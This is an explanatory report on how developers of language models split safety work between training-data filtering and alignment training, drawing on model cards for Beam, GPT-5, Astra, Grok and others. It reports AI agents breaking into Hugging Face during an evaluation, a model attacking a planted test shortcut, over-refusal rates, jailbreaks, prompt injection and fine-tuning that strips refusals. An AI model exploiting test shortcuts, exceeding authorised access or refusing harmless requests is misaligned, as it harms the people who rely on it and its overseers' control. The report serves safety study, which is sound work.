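# Why safety alignment training is treated as a separate layer from data mitigation in language model development

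## What are data mitigation and alignment training?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned.

Developers can make a language model less harmful at two points before release. Data mitigation changes the text the model learns from. Alignment training comes later and uses different tools to train the resulting text-predictor to behave well, for example to refuse certain requests.

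### From web pages to a released model

Reflection AI developed Beam, a model with about 501 billion weights that anyone can download. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the model's entire development, from raw web pages to release.

Reflection started with 245 billion web pages, some from commercial suppliers and some from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents. Reflection then sorted these by subject and removed more, which left about 111 trillion tokens, not counting non-English pages. Removing near-copies reduced this to 53 trillion tokens. Hand-set rules, such as those on document length, reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers that score writing quality reduced it to 9.7 trillion. Adding source code, scanned documents and non-English pages brought the final total to 13.7 trillion unique tokens.

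Reflection did nearly all of that cutting to improve quality. The safety measures take up one paragraph of a very long document. Reflection removed duplicates partly so that the model would memorise less, filtered out sexual content, and deleted or blacked out personal data. It plans to introduce detectors for individual harms with future models.

Pretraining comes next. In this first training stage, the longest measured in text, the model learns to predict the next token over the entire collection. Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, including repeats of the better material. The result is a base model, which is odd to talk to. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the day of the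 week on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Developers now usually add a shorter stage, midtraining, between the base model and the assistant, using selected and more specialised data. Beam's first round of midtraining used 850 billion tokens, three quarters of them science and programming, and its second used 100 billion tokens to extend how much text the model can handle at once. Definitions of midtraining vary. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of annealing-style phases in which developers refine the data and adjust the training schedule towards the end. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition of any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than the former and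 more than the latter.

Post-training is everything done to the weights after that to turn the model into an assistant or agent. It typically starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on examples of the responses the developer wants, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), which trains it on its own outputs, scored by a reward. Reflection did this twice from the same midtrained weights, producing an expert in coding, mathematics and tool use, and an "alignment teacher" trained in safety, accuracy and following instructions. Reflection then trained a third copy to match the token probabilities of whichever of the two suited the task, always using the alignment teacher for safety prompts. The company released this merged model after its own staff and outside firms tested it.

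A second example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), helps show the proportions of the stages. It documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI in detail, including how many days each stage took.

| Stage | Beam | Olmo 3, 32-billion-weight version | Safety work in Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 23.8 trillion tokens, under 4 weeks | 5.5 trillion tokens, about 45 days | Data mitigation, before training starts |
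| Midtraining, including longer texts | 950 billion tokens | Two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens, then 100 billion of long text; about 2.5 days | None reported |
| Post-training | SFT, RL, merging; the largest RL run took 4 weeks | SFT, preference tuning, RL; about 9 days | Alignment training |

Post-training used to be a short final stage, and for Olmo 3 it still was. Beam's main RL run lasted about as long as its pretraining and used more chips, but it focused on coding and reasoning. Safety made up a small share of the alignment teacher's much shorter runs. The stages also overlap somewhat, because Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into Olmo 3's midtraining data to prepare the model for later training.

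### Why a model absorbs harmful text

Pretraining adjusts the weights to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a document of T tokens it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where θ stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, x_{<t} for all the tokens before it, and π_θ for the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. A confident correct prediction costs little and a surprise costs a lot. If the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.1, that position adds about 2.3 to the loss. At 0.5 it adds about 0.7.

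The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the loss by 1.6, whether the token ends a nursery rhyme, an insult or a stranger's phone number. The formula has no term for whether the text is true, kind or safe to repeat, so training pushes the weights towards harmful text just as it does towards any other text of similar difficulty. The loss adds up over the whole collection, so a passage that occurs a thousand times is counted a thousand times.

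*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) argues that an objective that rewards imitating documents is misaligned with what people want unless they would want an assistant to write every one of those documents. Its examples of unwanted content include abuse, private data, false claims, and viewpoints that are more common online than in the population.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) write filtering as the same objective with one change. A scoring function, such as a classifier for toxic language, rates each document, and any document whose average score falls below a threshold contributes zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The learning rule stays the same. Which documents are excluded depends on the scoring function and on where the developer sets the threshold.

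### What counts as data mitigation

Data mitigation is any change made to training data to reduce harm. The most common form is data filtering, which removes whole documents. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual tools: keyword lists, and classifiers trained to spot material on weapons or detailed attack methods.

Redacting removes or masks only a span of a document, such as a home address, and keeps the rest. Deduplicating keeps the collection's content but changes how often each piece occurs. Reflection compares compact fingerprints of documents to find likely near-copies, checks most candidate pairs token by token, and keeps the better version of each pair. It tolerates removing some documents by mistake.

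Developers can also rewrite training data. For midtraining, Reflection turned technical forum threads into stand-alone questions and removed personal and site-specific details. The aim was to make better teaching material, so the mitigation was only a side effect. This ambiguity is common because the same operation can serve quality, copyright, privacy or safety, and developers often do not separate these aims.

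Labelling keeps harmful text in the training data and marks it. Korbak and colleagues tested a version that puts a marker before every sentence or line of code to show whether it scored well or badly. After training, the developer starts each generation with the marker for good text. The model has still learned from the bad text, but as an example of what the developer doesn't want.

### What counts as alignment training

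Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to shape how the model behaves, including what it refuses and how it acts when it has tools. Post-training also includes coding practice, which is not alignment training in this sense.

Demonstrations are the simplest method. A person, or increasingly another model, writes the response the developer wants, and SFT trains the model to reproduce it. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), SFT uses the same loss as pretraining at a much smaller scale, and the developer can compute it only on the answer's tokens so that the model learns to answer rather than ask. SFT is therefore still imitation, but of text the developer chose rather than whatever the web contained.

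Safety examples can be a tiny share of the training data. They made up 1.6% of the alignment teacher's supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples and under 0.2% of the tokens. Reflection picked them adversarially. It trained a model, searched for prompts that made the model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, added those prompts to the data, and trained again.

Preference rewards apply to whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict their choices, then uses RL to shift the language model towards answers that score highly. As Lambert explains, SFT teaches the model a particular response, while RLHF teaches it which responses are better and which to avoid. Olmo 3's preference tuning uses a simpler method called direct preference optimisation, which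 trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

Unlike those two methods, training on written policies requires the developer to write down what good behaviour is. Reflection's version follows a method from OpenAI called deliberative alignment. A model receives the safety policy with a request and drafts several answers, each with its reasoning. A second model discards drafts that help with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Another model rewrites the remaining drafts so that the reasoning weighs principles instead of reciting the policy. SFT then uses these answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the trained model has to produce the reasoning without seeing the rules.

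The RL that follows also uses a judge model, which passes a response only if it answers a harmless request, or refuses or redirects a harmful one. If only harmful requests were scored, a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. Even so, during RL the alignment teacher's score on harmful requests rose by 8.3% relative to the SFT model, while the rate at which it answered harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Merging the two teachers then reversed part of the gain and most of the drop. On Reflection's own conversational tests, the released Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and answers 81.5% of harmless ones.

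### Capability and propensity

One of the trivia questions that Reflection generated from its web data is about the north Texas newspaperman credited with inventing "Two-Alarm Chili", and the answer is Wick Fowler.

Suppose one developer deletes every page that connects Fowler with the chili from the training data. When a user asks who is connected with the chili, the model guesses or responds that it has no answer, and rewording the question won't bring out a connection it never learned. Another developer keeps the pages and trains the model to decline questions about chili. Neither model names Fowler, so a user might not be able to tell them apart from a single question. But the first model can still read the name from an article about Fowler if a user pastes one into the conversation, and the second learned the name in training and may reveal it in response to a cleverly worded question.

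A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. Deleting the pages changed the first model's capability, while training the second model to decline changed its propensity. The Frontier Model Forum makes much the same distinction between safeguards, placing data filtering under "capability limitation" and SFT on refusals and RLHF under "behavioral alignment".

Beam's training on trivia is an example of changing propensity alone. Reflection AI says calibration changes when the model answers, not what it knows. The judge gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model's chance of being right is above one half. Confident errors fell during training, while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same.

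As a first approximation, data mitigation acts on capability and alignment training on propensity, but this distinction does not define them. When Korbak and colleagues filtered toxic text out of pretraining data, their small models produced less of it unprompted, which is a change in what the models tended to write. RL on programming tasks, meanwhile, makes models more capable. Deleting documents also does not guarantee that a capability is gone, since a model may piece it together from harmless information that remains.

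Some safeguards operate outside training. Classifiers can screen what users type and what the model returns, staff can monitor for misuse, and a company can restrict who gets access to which features. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) uses the term "defence in depth" for combining safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The safeguards outside training depend on who runs the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model like Beam on their own machines without a classifier or a monitor, which leaves only the effects of training.

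## Which harms is each layer meant to prevent?

With each major model, developers publish a document, usually called a model card or system card, that describes the model's training data, training and safety test results. These documents show that developers use data mitigation mostly to keep the model from learning unwanted text, such as illegal sexual material, private details and passages it might recite. They use alignment training to prevent unwanted behavior, such as helping with a crime, refusing a harmless question or deleting the wrong files. Developers often use both to limit what the model reveals or knows about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

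Companies seldom explain why they assign a harm to one layer, so several reasons in the table are inferences from how the methods work.

| Harm | Data mitigation | Alignment training | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Remove it | Refuse requests for it | The material is illegal, and users can still ask for new material |
| Personal data | Remove or mask it | Refuse to disclose it | The model rarely needs it, but may meet it again through search |
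| Memorised text | Delete repeated copies | None reported for Beam | Repetition encourages memorising |
| Legal sexual content | Some developers remove it | Set limits by user or product | What is acceptable depends on the audience |
| CBRN knowledge | Some developers filter it | Refuse, or answer only in general terms | Attackers can undo refusals in open weights, but much of the science has legitimate uses |
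| Harmful requests | Little direct role | Refuse, redirect or answer safely | The harm depends on the request and the detail of the answer |
| Over-refusal | No direct role | Reward answers to harmless requests | Refusal training causes much of it |
| Harmful action by agents | Little direct role | Practise tasks with tools | The harm depends on what the user has authorised |

### Text that developers keep out

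The case for removal is clearest for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes using the company's Moderation API and other safety classifiers to keep out explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a similar filter for content that breaks child sexual abuse laws. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, also mentions hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

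None of this stops a user from asking for new material. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) therefore lists requests to create or distribute such material, or to entice children, among those the model must refuse. A separate filter screens what users type.

Whether to allow legal sexual content is closer to a product decision. Reflection AI and Google DeepMind filter it out of training data, which makes the decision for every user. xAI lets users forbid adult content in the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. OpenAI trained its flagship model to limit sexual content more strictly for users known or predicted to be under 18 (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). A data filter couldn't vary the limits by age, because the same weights serve adults and teenagers.

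Reflection AI removed some categories of personal data because training did not need them or because they were undesirable on "integrity grounds". OpenAI also filters personal information out of its training data, which matters because that data includes some ChatGPT conversations. Alignment training also plays a part, since a model with web search can find an address that it never learned. OpenAI's tests of whether GPT-5 complies with forbidden requests include a personal-data category.

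Deduplication is the main measure against a model reproducing its training text, because each extra copy of a text makes the model more likely to memorise it. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it uses "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" for its current models, but doesn't name the harms they target. xAI says it uses the same two methods for data quality and safety.

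### Weapons knowledge

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, gives the clearest example of using both layers against one harm. OpenAI filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. In post-training, it used deliberative alignment, the method that Reflection later followed, to teach the models to refuse illicit advice and resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

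OpenAI points out that once it releases a model's weights, a determined attacker can fine-tune the model to bypass refusals, and the company can neither add safeguards nor revoke access. That is a good reason to filter harmful knowledge out of the training data as well. It can't be the only reason, though, since OpenAI had already used the same filter for GPT-4o, whose weights it kept private.

xAI and Anthropic put more visible effort into the other end. xAI removed Grok 4 Fast's safeguards and tested it on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that stands in for hazardous knowledge. The model got 85.2% of the biology questions right, so whatever xAI's data filter removed, a good deal of relevant knowledge was still there. xAI relies on refusal training, a written policy in the system prompt, and input filters that reject requests about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic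 treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It deploys the model with automated filters that try to detect and block such use.

Beam has no reported CBRN data filter, and once someone downloads it, no filter on its use is guaranteed. In Reflection's testing, Beam correctly answered 48.5% of 200 molecular biology questions. SecureBio, which wrote the test, reports that the median score of expert biologists answering questions in their own fields was below 33%. The questions cover routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, so the score indicates how much of the underlying science the model has, but not whether it could help anyone build a weapon.

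Reflection's case for releasing Beam depends on a comparison with models that are already available. The company rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially change the threat relative to comparable open-weight models. Beam came eighth of 13 models on the molecular biology test. This argument concerns the added risk of one more release, and its validity does not depend on whether Beam's training data was filtered. Beam's own safeguard against requests for weapons help is its refusal training.

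Knowledge of hacking is harder to separate from useful knowledge. xAI notes in its card that few topics in cybersecurity are purely offensive, so its tests of hacking skill also measure abilities that defenders need. A data filter for hacking would have the same problem, because the documents that explain how a vulnerability works are the same documents a programmer reads to fix it.

### Harmful requests and over-refusal

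In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explains why it changed its approach to refusals. Developers had traditionally trained models either to help as much as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the safety policy allowed the prompt. This worked for openly malicious prompts but was brittle when users hid their purpose. It also worked poorly for biology and cybersecurity, because a general answer can be safe when a detailed answer to the same question is dangerous.

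OpenAI's replacement for refusal training, safe-completions, assesses the model's answer instead of trying to classify the user's intent. The model is trained to give the most helpful answer that stays within the policy. OpenAI reports that this made its model safer and much more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained on refusals, and that controlled internal experiments showed the same result. A data filter can't make this distinction, because the safe and dangerous answers rely on the same knowledge.

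Over-refusal belongs to alignment training because teaching a model to refuse can make it refuse too much. xAI tries to limit this by instructing Grok 4 Fast to decline only requests that show clear intent to cause serious harm, because there is often too little context to distinguish malice from curiosity. xAI reports that with this policy in the system prompt, the model refuses far more harmful requests and is more precise about what it refuses. The model answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's own test set, even with jailbreaks.

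Reflection couldn't rely on a system prompt, because anyone running an open-weight model can delete the prompt. The alignment teacher therefore had to learn to apply the policy without seeing it. In some of its SFT examples, an earlier turn contained harmful material, and Reflection trained the model only on the final turn, where it recovers and refuses. This prepares the model for attacks in which someone writes the start of a compliant answer and leaves the model to continue.

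Safety then made up a fixed 5% of the alignment teacher's RL. Most of the safety tasks were single questions, and the rest were longer conversations, jailbreaks and tool-use tasks. Reflection used five harmful tasks for every harmless one and dropped tasks that the SFT model already handled reliably.

The judge that scored the responses received different information for each type of task. For a jailbreak, it also received the plain request behind the attack, because the attack might encode a dangerous question in a cipher or bury it among innocent ones. A judge given only the disguised version could mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one.

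Merging the teacher with the coding and reasoning expert partly reversed RL's shift towards refusal. The merged model refused 4.4% fewer harmful requests than the teacher and answered 9.9% more harmless ones. If these changes compound with those from RL, the merged model refuses about 3.5% more harmful requests than the SFT model and answers about 1.6% fewer harmless ones. This is a small net change for two further stages of training, although the merge also had to add the other expert's skills.

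When Reflection increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion weights and kept the data and method the same, over-refusals fell by 48.7%, while the teacher's pass rate on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. A larger model seems to be better at recognising that a question is harmless, so some over-refusal may come from limited ability rather than excessive caution in the training data.

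Reflection says the released Beam refuses or redirects at least as many harmful requests as any other open-weight model on the same trade-off curve. But in Reflection's conversational tests, Beam answers about one in nine harmful requests and fails to answer nearly one in five harmless ones.

### Harmful action by agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email, running code or buying things. Most of what can go wrong with an agent isn't in any document that a filter could remove. For example, whether an agent causes harm by paying an invoice depends on whether the user approved the payment.

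OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to stop and ask for approval. It then tested the model in simulated workplaces where instructions were ambiguous and permissions were confusing, but there was always a safe way to finish the task. Without the approval policy in its instructions, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy, the rates were 3.0% and 8.0%. Most of Astra's advantage therefore came from changes to the model, while Sol depended more on having the policy in its instructions.

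OpenAI ran another test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. It gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an illegitimate shortcut in the surrounding test system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on that setup, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that this training generalises to other situations. OpenAI cautions that Astra's result on two planted services does not establish that it would respect every boundary elsewhere.

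Attackers can also hide instructions in the web pages and emails that agents read, a technique called prompt injection. Filtering the training data doesn't directly defend against this, because the attacker writes the text after training. Reflection included prompt injections and dangerous tool calls in the alignment teacher's RL, and told the judge which action would be unsafe. OpenAI uses an automated attacker to generate injections for training.

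These defences are still incomplete. Anthropic gave its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 control of a computer and asked it to carry out 112 harmful tasks, such as collecting people's data without permission. The model refused 82.6%, up from 58.9% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards in its products.

### How the division developed

The division between data mitigation and safety training predates ChatGPT. In June 2022, OpenAI described the "pre-training mitigations" for its image generator, DALL-E 2. It had removed violent and sexual images from the training data and deduplicated the rest to make the model less likely to reproduce training pictures. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 described both layers for a language model. OpenAI filtered erotic text out of the pretraining data, then used RLHF to shape how the model answered harmful requests. Both layers have since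 widened. By GPT-4o, the filters also covered CBRN material, and by GPT-5, OpenAI had moved from training on refusals to training on safe-completions.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists the two separately, giving filtering and cleaning training data as one example of a mitigation and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as another. The training-data summary that OpenAI published for Astra has a field for how the company removes illegal content, but no field for how it trains the model to behave.

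Some developers now describe work that doesn't fit neatly into either layer. In the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind lists "conditional pre-training" among its mitigations, next to dataset filtering and RL, but doesn't explain the term. It may resemble the method that Korbak and colleagues tested, which marks good and bad text during pretraining. OpenAI writes that its alignment improvements for Astra range from the composition of pretraining data to RL grading. By that description, choosing pretraining data is part of alignment work, and the layers differ more in timing than in purpose.

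### What the documents leave out

Developers publish far more about behaviour than about data. Reflection reports how many tokens each of its quality filters removed, but gives no such figures when it describes its filters for sexual content and personal data. OpenAI describes the gpt-oss CBRN filter in one sentence, and the Astra card describes data filtering in one sentence too. In the EU summary, OpenAI writes that its measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers, but gives no amounts or error rates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for details of data processing.

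The compute and effort required probably explain part of this. A developer can measure refusals with just the finished model and a set of prompts, but measuring what a filter achieved requires a second model trained on the unfiltered data. For a model of Beam's size, that would mean repeating a pretraining run of nearly four weeks. A developer can make the comparison with smaller models, but then has to argue that the result holds at full size. This doesn't explain why counts of the documents removed by filters are also missing, since counting them would take almost no effort.

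The gap makes it hard to tell which layer produced a result. Meta reports that its model Muse Spark strongly refuses requests about biological and chemical weapons, and attributes this to pretraining data filtering, safety post-training and system-level guardrails together. The company tested the model before and after applying safety mitigations. This comparison can measure the effect of post-training and guardrails, but not of the data filter, which had shaped the weights before either test.

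## Why do developers not do it all in one step?

Most of the reasons developers publish explain why they use both data mitigation and alignment training, and fewer explain why they keep the two separate. A developer might need both because each works where the other fails, but could still have one team plan them together from a single list of harms.

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report describes the practices of its own member companies, so it is a good source for developers' own reasons. Its two categories, capability limitation and behavioral alignment, correspond roughly to changing what a model can do and what it tends to do.

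The Forum acknowledges limits to both data filtering and alignment training. Much of the text a filter might remove is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful applications. Models can also assemble a dangerous ability from harmless text, and anyone can supply the missing knowledge later through the prompt or by fine-tuning. Alignment training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying ability. A few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo it, jailbreaks get around it, and patching against jailbreaks can cause over-refusal. The reward may also be flawed, so that a model learns to please the scorer or picks up a different goal that happens to score well. Developers also have no reliable way to measure how well the training worked.

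| Reason for the division | Kind | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on who asks and why | Technical | Implied by the Frontier Model Forum's advice on verified users |
| Removing dual-use text harms legitimate work | Technical | The Forum states it |
| Harmless text can add up to a dangerous ability | Technical | The Forum states it |
| Post-training is easier to repeat than pretraining | Cost | Inferred from how developers work |
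| Testing one safeguard at a time locates the weakness | Organisation | The Forum states it, about safeguards in general |
| Separate teams need not wait for each other | Organisation | Inferred from Beam's development |

### Who is asking

Filtering the training data affects every user, so it can shut out people with good reasons to ask. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might give verified medical researchers a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens, so that they can work on vaccines. The developer can do this if the restriction is a trained refusal, but if it removed the information about how a pathogen spreads from the training data, relaxing the model's refusals won't provide it.

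Crude filters cause part of this problem, and better ones can fix that part. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that a word like "virus" may concern virology or computer security, depending on context. Their classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, so it can filter out a medical phrase and keep the rest of the page. But no classifier can determine from a document who will later ask the model about its contents.

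A model trained to weigh a user's purpose can judge it only from what the user says, and a person planning an attack can claim to be a doctor. The importance of context is therefore a good reason not to rely on filters alone, but a weaker reason for alignment training than it first appears. Developers also need identity checks, which a company can enforce only if it runs the model itself.

### Knowledge with two uses

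The Frontier Model Forum gives data on biological sequences and pathogens as its example of dual-use text. This data helps a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. The Forum warns that removing all such content would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security.

That warning is about removing all of the dangerous material. A developer could instead remove only the most dangerous part, and the public evidence conflicts on how well that works. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, their models lost a little ability in biology and none that they could detect in other sciences. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text on biological threats and saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Neither result is much evidence of how filtering affects biologists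 who need the removed material, and they are the people most likely to notice that it is missing.

Anthropic reached a less hopeful conclusion. An employee who works on preventing misuse has said publicly that filtering only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities in those areas. Broader filtering had mixed results, and doing better would probably have meant removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry text. The employee gave no figures and didn't describe the filter, so it's hard to tell whether the filter was too crude or the dangerous knowledge was too entangled with the rest of biology and chemistry.

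Cybersecurity has the same problem, and there is now one example from a very large model. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-weight class. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company removed cyber-related material from its training data and kept general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. Nobody outside the company has verified this. If the results are accurate, some hacking ability can be separated from programming ability. Even so, the model reportedly kept most of its hacking ability and still beat its predecessor.

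### Dangerous ability from harmless text

Even a filter that caught every dangerous document might not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that combines general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis. A developer can't filter out both subjects and still have a useful model.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built MedSafetyWorld, a synthetic environment with an exact definition of safety, and found that models trained there on safe data could still generalise to unsafe behaviour. They designed the environment to make this easy, so the result is better evidence that it can happen than of how often it does.

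In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien (2026) expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. A reader had earlier objected that a model trained without bomb-making instructions might still answer a question about a compact device that releases a lot of energy in under a second. It would use the same reasoning that makes it useful to an engineer, so removing that reasoning would make the model less useful.

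This objection gets stronger as models get better at reasoning, but it does not make filtering pointless. Rathi and Radford accept that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from material in the prompt. They argue that such a model would still have to reason at length about the task, and its written reasoning would give a monitoring classifier far more information than a short request does. This benefit is lost when an attacker runs the model on their own machine, where nobody else monitors it.

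### Changing course after training

Filtering itself takes little computation. EleutherAI, which worked on the *Deep Ignorance* paper with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports in its summary article that filtering over 400 million documents took less than 1% of the total training computation. Most documents needed only a check against a list of about 6,000 terms. A classifier assessed the rest, which contained at least two of the terms.

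Changing a filter after pretraining is expensive. Suppose testers discover a month before release that a model explains a dangerous laboratory technique. The developer can write new training examples and run another round of post-training, but removing the technique from the pretraining data would mean pretraining the model again.

Microsoft AI (2026) describes the cheaper kind of process for its model MAI-Thinking-1. The company trains for both safety and helpfulness in RL, measures progress on internal safety benchmarks, and has testers attack the model throughout development so that it can fix vulnerabilities before release. Reflection AI similarly searched repeatedly for prompts that broke its alignment teacher. Neither company says that this is why it separates the layers, but a process that depends on finding failures and retraining needs a stage that the developer can afford to repeat.

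Developers can add knowledge to a model much more dependably than they can remove it. In experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford found that most of the effect of filtering comes early in pretraining. They infer that a developer could teach dual-use material back to a filtered model fairly efficiently, though this would still be expensive for an attacker. Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge a model already has, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that fine-tuning on a small dataset may restore it.

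If this holds for larger models, a developer who is unsure about some material should filter it out and restore it later if needed. Reflection did something closer to the opposite with Beam, putting off filters for individual harms until future models.

Developers also have a technical reason to leave judgements about behaviour until late in development. They have to build a data filter before the new model exists, using another model to decide what counts as harmful. Rathi and Radford used labels from models far more capable than the ones they were training. A company training the most capable model has no stronger model to label its data, and Rathi and Radford expect this gap in capability to become harder to find as models grow. Post-training can draw on what the new model has already learned, including about harm.

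Separating the layers is probably also convenient for the people doing the work. Reflection kept its alignment teacher separate from the coding expert until the final merge. It also appointed a "rev captain" for each pillar of the project to track changes and coordinate the launch of a training run, and it fixed the code in a release branch before each run. This suggests that one group can improve refusals while another works on programming, without either having to revisit the web data. This is an inference, since Reflection doesn't give it as a reason for separating the layers.

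### Finding the weak layer

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards individually because this shows more precisely which one is weak, reveals problems earlier, and lets the developer fix the right part. It also recommends testing them together, since safeguards that work alone can still fail when combined.

Filters are harder to test individually because doing so requires training a second, unfiltered model. EleutherAI and its collaborators did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, keeping everything except the data the same. Moonshot's comparison is at a far larger scale, but it doesn't isolate one layer, because the company had removed material from both its text and its RL tasks. The two scores therefore don't show how much each removal contributed.

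So testing is a good reason to be able to switch each safeguard on and off, but it does little to justify two teams choosing their safeguards without consulting each other.

### Open and closed models

How much a developer needs a data filter depends heavily on who will hold the weights. A company that keeps them can add classifiers and monitoring, and replace the model when someone finds a new jailbreak. Anthropic chose classifiers to guard against chemical and biological misuse, partly because it can adapt them to new attacks more easily than a data filter.

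A more general argument supports that choice. Even if a perfect filter left no trace of dangerous knowledge in the weights and damaged nothing else, a model that can search the web could still look the knowledge up and reason about it. To prevent that, the developer needs either alignment training that stops the model from helping or a monitor that catches it when it does. But if either worked reliably, the developer wouldn't need the filter.

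The argument is strong for a closed model if its safeguards work reliably, which is hard to achieve. Filtering the training data would still help when the classifier fails or if someone steals the weights. The argument doesn't work for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can turn off the monitor and train away the refusals. EleutherAI criticises adapting safeguards designed for hosted models to open ones, since fine-tuning can remove them even by accident. In its tests, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text broke the post-training safeguards, while the filtered models regained none of the filtered knowledge.

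The UK's AI Security Institute calls the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that British and American government testers also found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, the earlier Moonshot model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Removing data from its successor's training set looks like a reasonable response, since better refusals would still have been easy to remove.

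But filtering doesn't solve the open-weight problem. O'Brien, who led the *Deep Ignorance* work, now worries that his paper was too optimistic and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. An attacker can fine-tune a filtered model on the removed material or put it in the prompt.

In 2025, O'Brien thought the second attack mattered less. He reasoned that a person with a search tool that finds dangerous documents could read them without a model's help, so the model would add little. He now thinks he was wrong because he had only chatbots in mind. He knows how to code, yet he gets a lot of help from agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who already has the right documents could gain a lot from a model that can act on them. O'Brien wants developers to invest in safeguards that survive fine-tuning and stop a model from reasoning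 about dangerous text in its prompt. He considers this an unsolved scientific problem rather than a matter of scaling up known methods.

### A public model and a trusted one

If only a few people need the dual-use knowledge, a developer might avoid the trade-off by making two models. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. The developer could pretrain once on filtered text, then train a copy of the model on the missing material. Each version would then go through its own alignment training.

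EleutherAI proposes a lighter approach, in which the company could keep a single filtered model and connect it to databases of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is working with it. This relies on filtered models still being able to use dangerous information that appears in the prompt, which is a weakness in an open model but could be useful in a hosted one.

Both proposals depend on the company controlling access, so neither helps once it has published the full model's weights. The company must also be able to tell trusted users from everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum recommends identity checks and monitoring for people with looser restrictions, but notes that checks raise privacy concerns and that detailed monitoring may be inappropriate for users who handle classified information.

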